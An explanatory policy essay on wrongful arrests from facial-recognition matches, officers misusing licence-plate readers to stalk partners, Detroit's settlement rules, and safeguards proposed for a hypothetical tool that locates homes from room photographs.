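A facial recognition program converts a photograph of an unknown person into a numerical template. It scores how similar this is to templates of known faces, often from mugshots or driving licences, and lists the closest candidates. At most one person on the list can be the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the scores.

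Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida shows what can happen next. The details are allegations, not a court's findings, and come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in his lawsuit against the police.

In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the suspect through facial recognition and reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The figure measured how similar the software's templates of the two faces were, not the probability that Dillon was the man.

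Police then showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager, who picked him and wrote that she was completely sure. But she had also said that the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon had told the investigating officer by phone that he had never visited the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. According to the complaint, the officer left the manager's remark about a regular customer, Dillon's statements and the plate reader results out of the warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

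The manager's choice was probably not independent confirmation of the program's match. The program had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. Police normally fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble the candidate, so an innocent lookalike is likely to be closer to the witness's memory than anyone else shown, and the witness is likely to repeat the program's mistake.

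Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed tainted lineups. In other cases the only check was an officer's own comparison of two photographs. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail after Maryland police relied on such comparisons to get warrants for her.

Even officers who follow their department's policy can make this mistake. In New York, a reviewer chose Trevis Williams from facial recognition results, and the victim then picked him from six photographs, which gave police probable cause to arrest him. Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not ask Amazon about him, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. The police department disputes that it has made false arrests based on facial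 recognition matches.

Similarly, if a program returned the wrong flat because its living room had the same windows and fireplace, a witness who had visited the right one might well mistake it for the room they had seen. Officers would need to confirm the match with something other than the room's appearance, such as evidence that the person who took the photograph had lived at the address. An address can also be harder to confirm than a face, because officers often can't see the room without entering the home.

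### The Florida cases and the "investigative lead" policy

Florida police generally say that a match is an investigative lead, not proof. Jacksonville Beach had a written order saying this when its officer applied for the warrant against Dillon. Officials in Pinellas County, who run a face database that at least 196 agencies could use in 2022, also say that officers must investigate independently.

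At least two other wrongful arrests in Florida followed incorrect matches. Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess in August 2025 for fraud and theft he hadn't committed, despite a policy that a match is not probable cause. This account comes from *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026), a summary of local television reports by the campaign group Ban the Cams. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

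The older case of Willie Allen Lynch is harder to classify. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives identified him from a poor photograph as the seller in a $50 drug deal, although the program had rated the match as low-confidence. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the court did not give him enough information about the system to challenge it properly. Yu and Wessler do not include him in their list of wrongful arrests.

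The police position is sound but incomplete. An officer who had treated the match to Dillon as a lead would have looked into the "regular customer" remark and probably dropped him as a suspect. But the Jacksonville Beach order didn't specify what evidence an officer needed before arranging a lineup or seeking a warrant, or what to tell the judge about the technology. A policy on Raven that merely called its results leads would have the same weakness.

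### How many wrongful arrests are known

Published counts differ mainly because new cases keep coming to light. Some accounts from 2026 give "at least nine" and others "more than a dozen". Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raised the total to 15 in June, apparently by adding Richardson. Five of the 15 cases became public between January and June 2026. A list compiled at the end of 2025 would have had at most ten names, so a count of nine is probably just out of date.

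According to News4JAX (2026), a Jacksonville news outlet, Dillon's lawyers put the number at more than two dozen. Their complaint, filed a month later, gives 15, which is better supported.

The true total is very probably higher. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, and the police had not told the court that facial recognition was involved. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty, and Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, described the pressure to do so in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. But a count of known mistakes doesn't give an error rate without the total number of searches.

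### Why a rare error can still mislead

A program that searches a large collection can return mostly wrong candidates even if its individual comparisons are very rarely wrong. The following figures are invented and are not estimates of Raven's accuracy.

Suppose a program compares a photograph of a living room with pictures of one million homes, and falsely matches one wrong home in every 100,000. The vendor could truthfully advertise that it rejects 99.999% of wrong homes. A single search would still produce about ten false matches:

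1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Suppose also that the right home is always in the collection and the program always matches it. The detective then has 11 candidates, and one picked at random has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being correct. That seems too low to be the "fair probability" a warrant requires. If the right home is missing from the collection, the detective still gets about ten candidates, all wrong.

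Narrowing the search greatly reduces false matches. If other evidence already placed the home in a district of 10,000 homes, the same program would produce only about one false match in every ten searches. Over many such searches, ten of every 11 candidates would be right. A detective should therefore do the ordinary work of narrowing the area before running the program, not only afterwards.

Real results could be better or worse than this. A program that ranks its candidates well would put the right home first more often than chance. But errors would probably cluster, because flats in one development may have identical kitchens. Raven may not compare homes in this way. Whatever its method, a department would need to know how often Raven is wrong on photographs like those its detectives use, including photographs of homes Raven has no data on.

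### Detroit's rules after three wrongful arrests

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests, and the city has since adopted some of the strictest rules on facial recognition in the country. It had already ruled in 2019 that a match was only a lead, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking in 2023.

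The stricter rules came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police arrested for shoplifting in January 2020 and held for about 30 hours. The employee who picked him from a lineup had seen the theft only on surveillance video. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028. Its main rules are:

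- Officers may request a search only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner before a match becomes a lead.
- Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup, and the lineup can't include an image that came from facial recognition.
- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. Officers need further evidence and the written approval of two commanders.
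- Any warrant request must include a report on the search, covering the quality of the photograph and anything that might make the result unreliable.
- An audit log must record who ran each search, when, why and for which case.

The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the program matched only one, the match deserves more suspicion. In its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), the ACLU called a lineup based only on a match "rigged" and described the new rules as the best in the nation for departments that insist on using the technology.

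Detroit's use of facial recognition has fallen sharply. Police ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, then 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no policy violations that year.

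The department credits the stricter rules for the fall in searches. They probably explain much of it, but searches were already declining before the settlement, and the police chief had announced tighter rules in August 2023.

It is also unclear how many more crimes might have been solved if searches had not fallen. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. Michigan State Police argue that banning the technology would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk. The figures also don't prove that the rules prevent wrongful arrests. The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after 2023, but with 37 searches in two years there was little opportunity for one.

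### Officers who look up people they know

Plate readers are usually accurate enough to track a car around a city, so an officer can misuse them even when they work correctly. The cameras photograph passing cars, and an officer can enter a plate number to see where and when the car appeared, generally without a warrant.

*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (The Washington Post, August 2026) identified at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers without authorisation. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had tracked their wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. Some officers have pleaded guilty, while others deny wrongdoing or are awaiting trial.

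A police chief in Georgia searched for his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The former girlfriend had paid mechanics to look for a tracker on her car, and said she hadn't felt safe asking his police force for help. When she asked for a restraining order, a judge refused because she couldn't prove that the stalking was continuing. The judge suggested that she complain to the local sheriff's office, which referred the case to state investigators. They arrested the chief in November 2025, but he died before trial.

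The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists a much larger total, 279 incidents by late 2026. The Institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Its total isn't comparable with the Post's because it also includes camera errors, improper data sharing and wrongful stops, as well as cases that surfaced after August. The database lists no incident involving the LAPD or police in Miami-Dade, but this is only slightly reassuring because it excludes vehicle-mounted cameras, which the LAPD uses heavily.

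Flock's defenders say the number of cases is tiny. The company has 140,000 active users, so 50 officers would be about 1 in 2,800. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, called the issue "truly a nonissue" and pointed out that the logs had helped to catch the officers. But the figure includes only officers who were caught. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* also cites an Associated Press investigation from a decade ago that found hundreds of officers misusing older police databases to look up partners, neighbours and journalists. A program that finds homes would offer the same temptation.

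Two allegations in the Institute's database are especially relevant to Raven. A woman in Massachusetts who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive former partner, a police officer, discovered that he had been looking her up. In San Jose, an officer lost his job after allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser. Someone in hiding might send a relative a picture of her new living room without giving the address. If an officer could get the address from that picture, a single search would be enough to find her.

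### The false reason in Milwaukee

Between March 26 and May 26, 2025, Milwaukee police officer Josue Ayala searched 179 times while on duty for the license plates of someone he was dating and that person's former partner. Department policy required a reason for every search. Ayala entered "investigation" each time, according to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026).

The word was plausible because almost any proper search is part of an investigation. Other departments' logs are no more informative. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that fewer than 3% of searches had a link to a criminal case.

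One of Ayala's victims exposed him by entering a plate number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs released as public records. The department learned of the misuse in December 2025, according to the Milwaukee Police Department's *Milwaukee Police Officer Charged with Misconduct for Misuse of Flock Technology* (2026), more than six months after the last search. Ayala resigned, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a year's probation and a $500 fine.

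The department's internal log had recorded every search, but nobody had acted on it. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere. Internal checks uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it examined, and most came to light because victims complained. Flock says that officers can't alter its logs, but someone still has to review them to catch misuse.

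Milwaukee has since withdrawn most officers' access and required them to reapply and explain why they need it. The city's civilian Fire and Police Commission will check a random sample of searches. Internal review is weaker because investigators may misuse the system themselves. Prosecutors have charged a detective who had investigated another officer's misuse of Flock with misusing it himself.

### Safeguards for a tool like Raven

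The Dillon case suggests that officers should need evidence independent of the room's appearance before they ask for a warrant to enter the home. They should also have to give the magistrate the tool's full output, including other candidates, along with its known error rate and any evidence against the address. These requirements would slow some investigations and end others, because sometimes the room is the only clue. Disclosure would also give defence lawyers, and eventually criminals, a better idea of how the tool works. In an emergency, officers could still go to the address and knock while they looked for confirmation.

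Limiting Raven to serious crimes and a few trained staff would reduce both mistakes and the temptation to misuse it. The limits would mostly hurt victims of lesser crimes. Under a rule like Detroit's, a detective couldn't use Raven to find a room full of stolen bicycles unless the theft was part of a violent crime or home invasion.

Milwaukee's experience shows that requiring officers to type a reason is not enough to prevent misuse. The software could require a case number and check it against the department's records before running a query, and a second person could confirm that the photograph belonged to the case. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, argues that mandatory case numbers would make lies harder to tell and easier to detect, at least in a department that cares enough to check. Flock makes this requirement optional. Detectives may not have a case number in the first hour after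 a kidnapping, so a supervisor could approve an urgent query and complete the record the next day.

Automatic checks for suspicious patterns would catch less misuse of Raven than of plate readers. Flock introduced an optional feature in April 2026 that flags repeated searches for the same car, and police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it found signs of misconduct. A stalker has to keep searching for a car because it moves, but could find a home with a single query that looks like thousands of others. Someone outside the chain of command would need to compare a sample of queries with the case files, which takes staff time and access to confidential investigations.

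Public logs are also harder to design for photographs than for license plates, because a driver can look up her plate number, but a woman whose picture an officer has put through Raven may not know which picture it was. Publishing the pictures or addresses would expose the people the log was meant to protect. A department could instead publish the date, type of crime and outcome of each query, and let residents ask an independent reviewer whether their address had come up. The reviewer would have to delay some answers, because suspects could otherwise use the service to find out whether police were looking for them.

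The Institute for Justice would go further and require a warrant for every plate search. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that plate information is usually urgent and that waiting for a judge could delay the response to a threat. His objection is reasonable for a fleeing car but much weaker for a photograph of a room in a burglary case that is several weeks old, where a day's delay would rarely matter. An exception for emergencies would cover most of the cases where a delay did matter.
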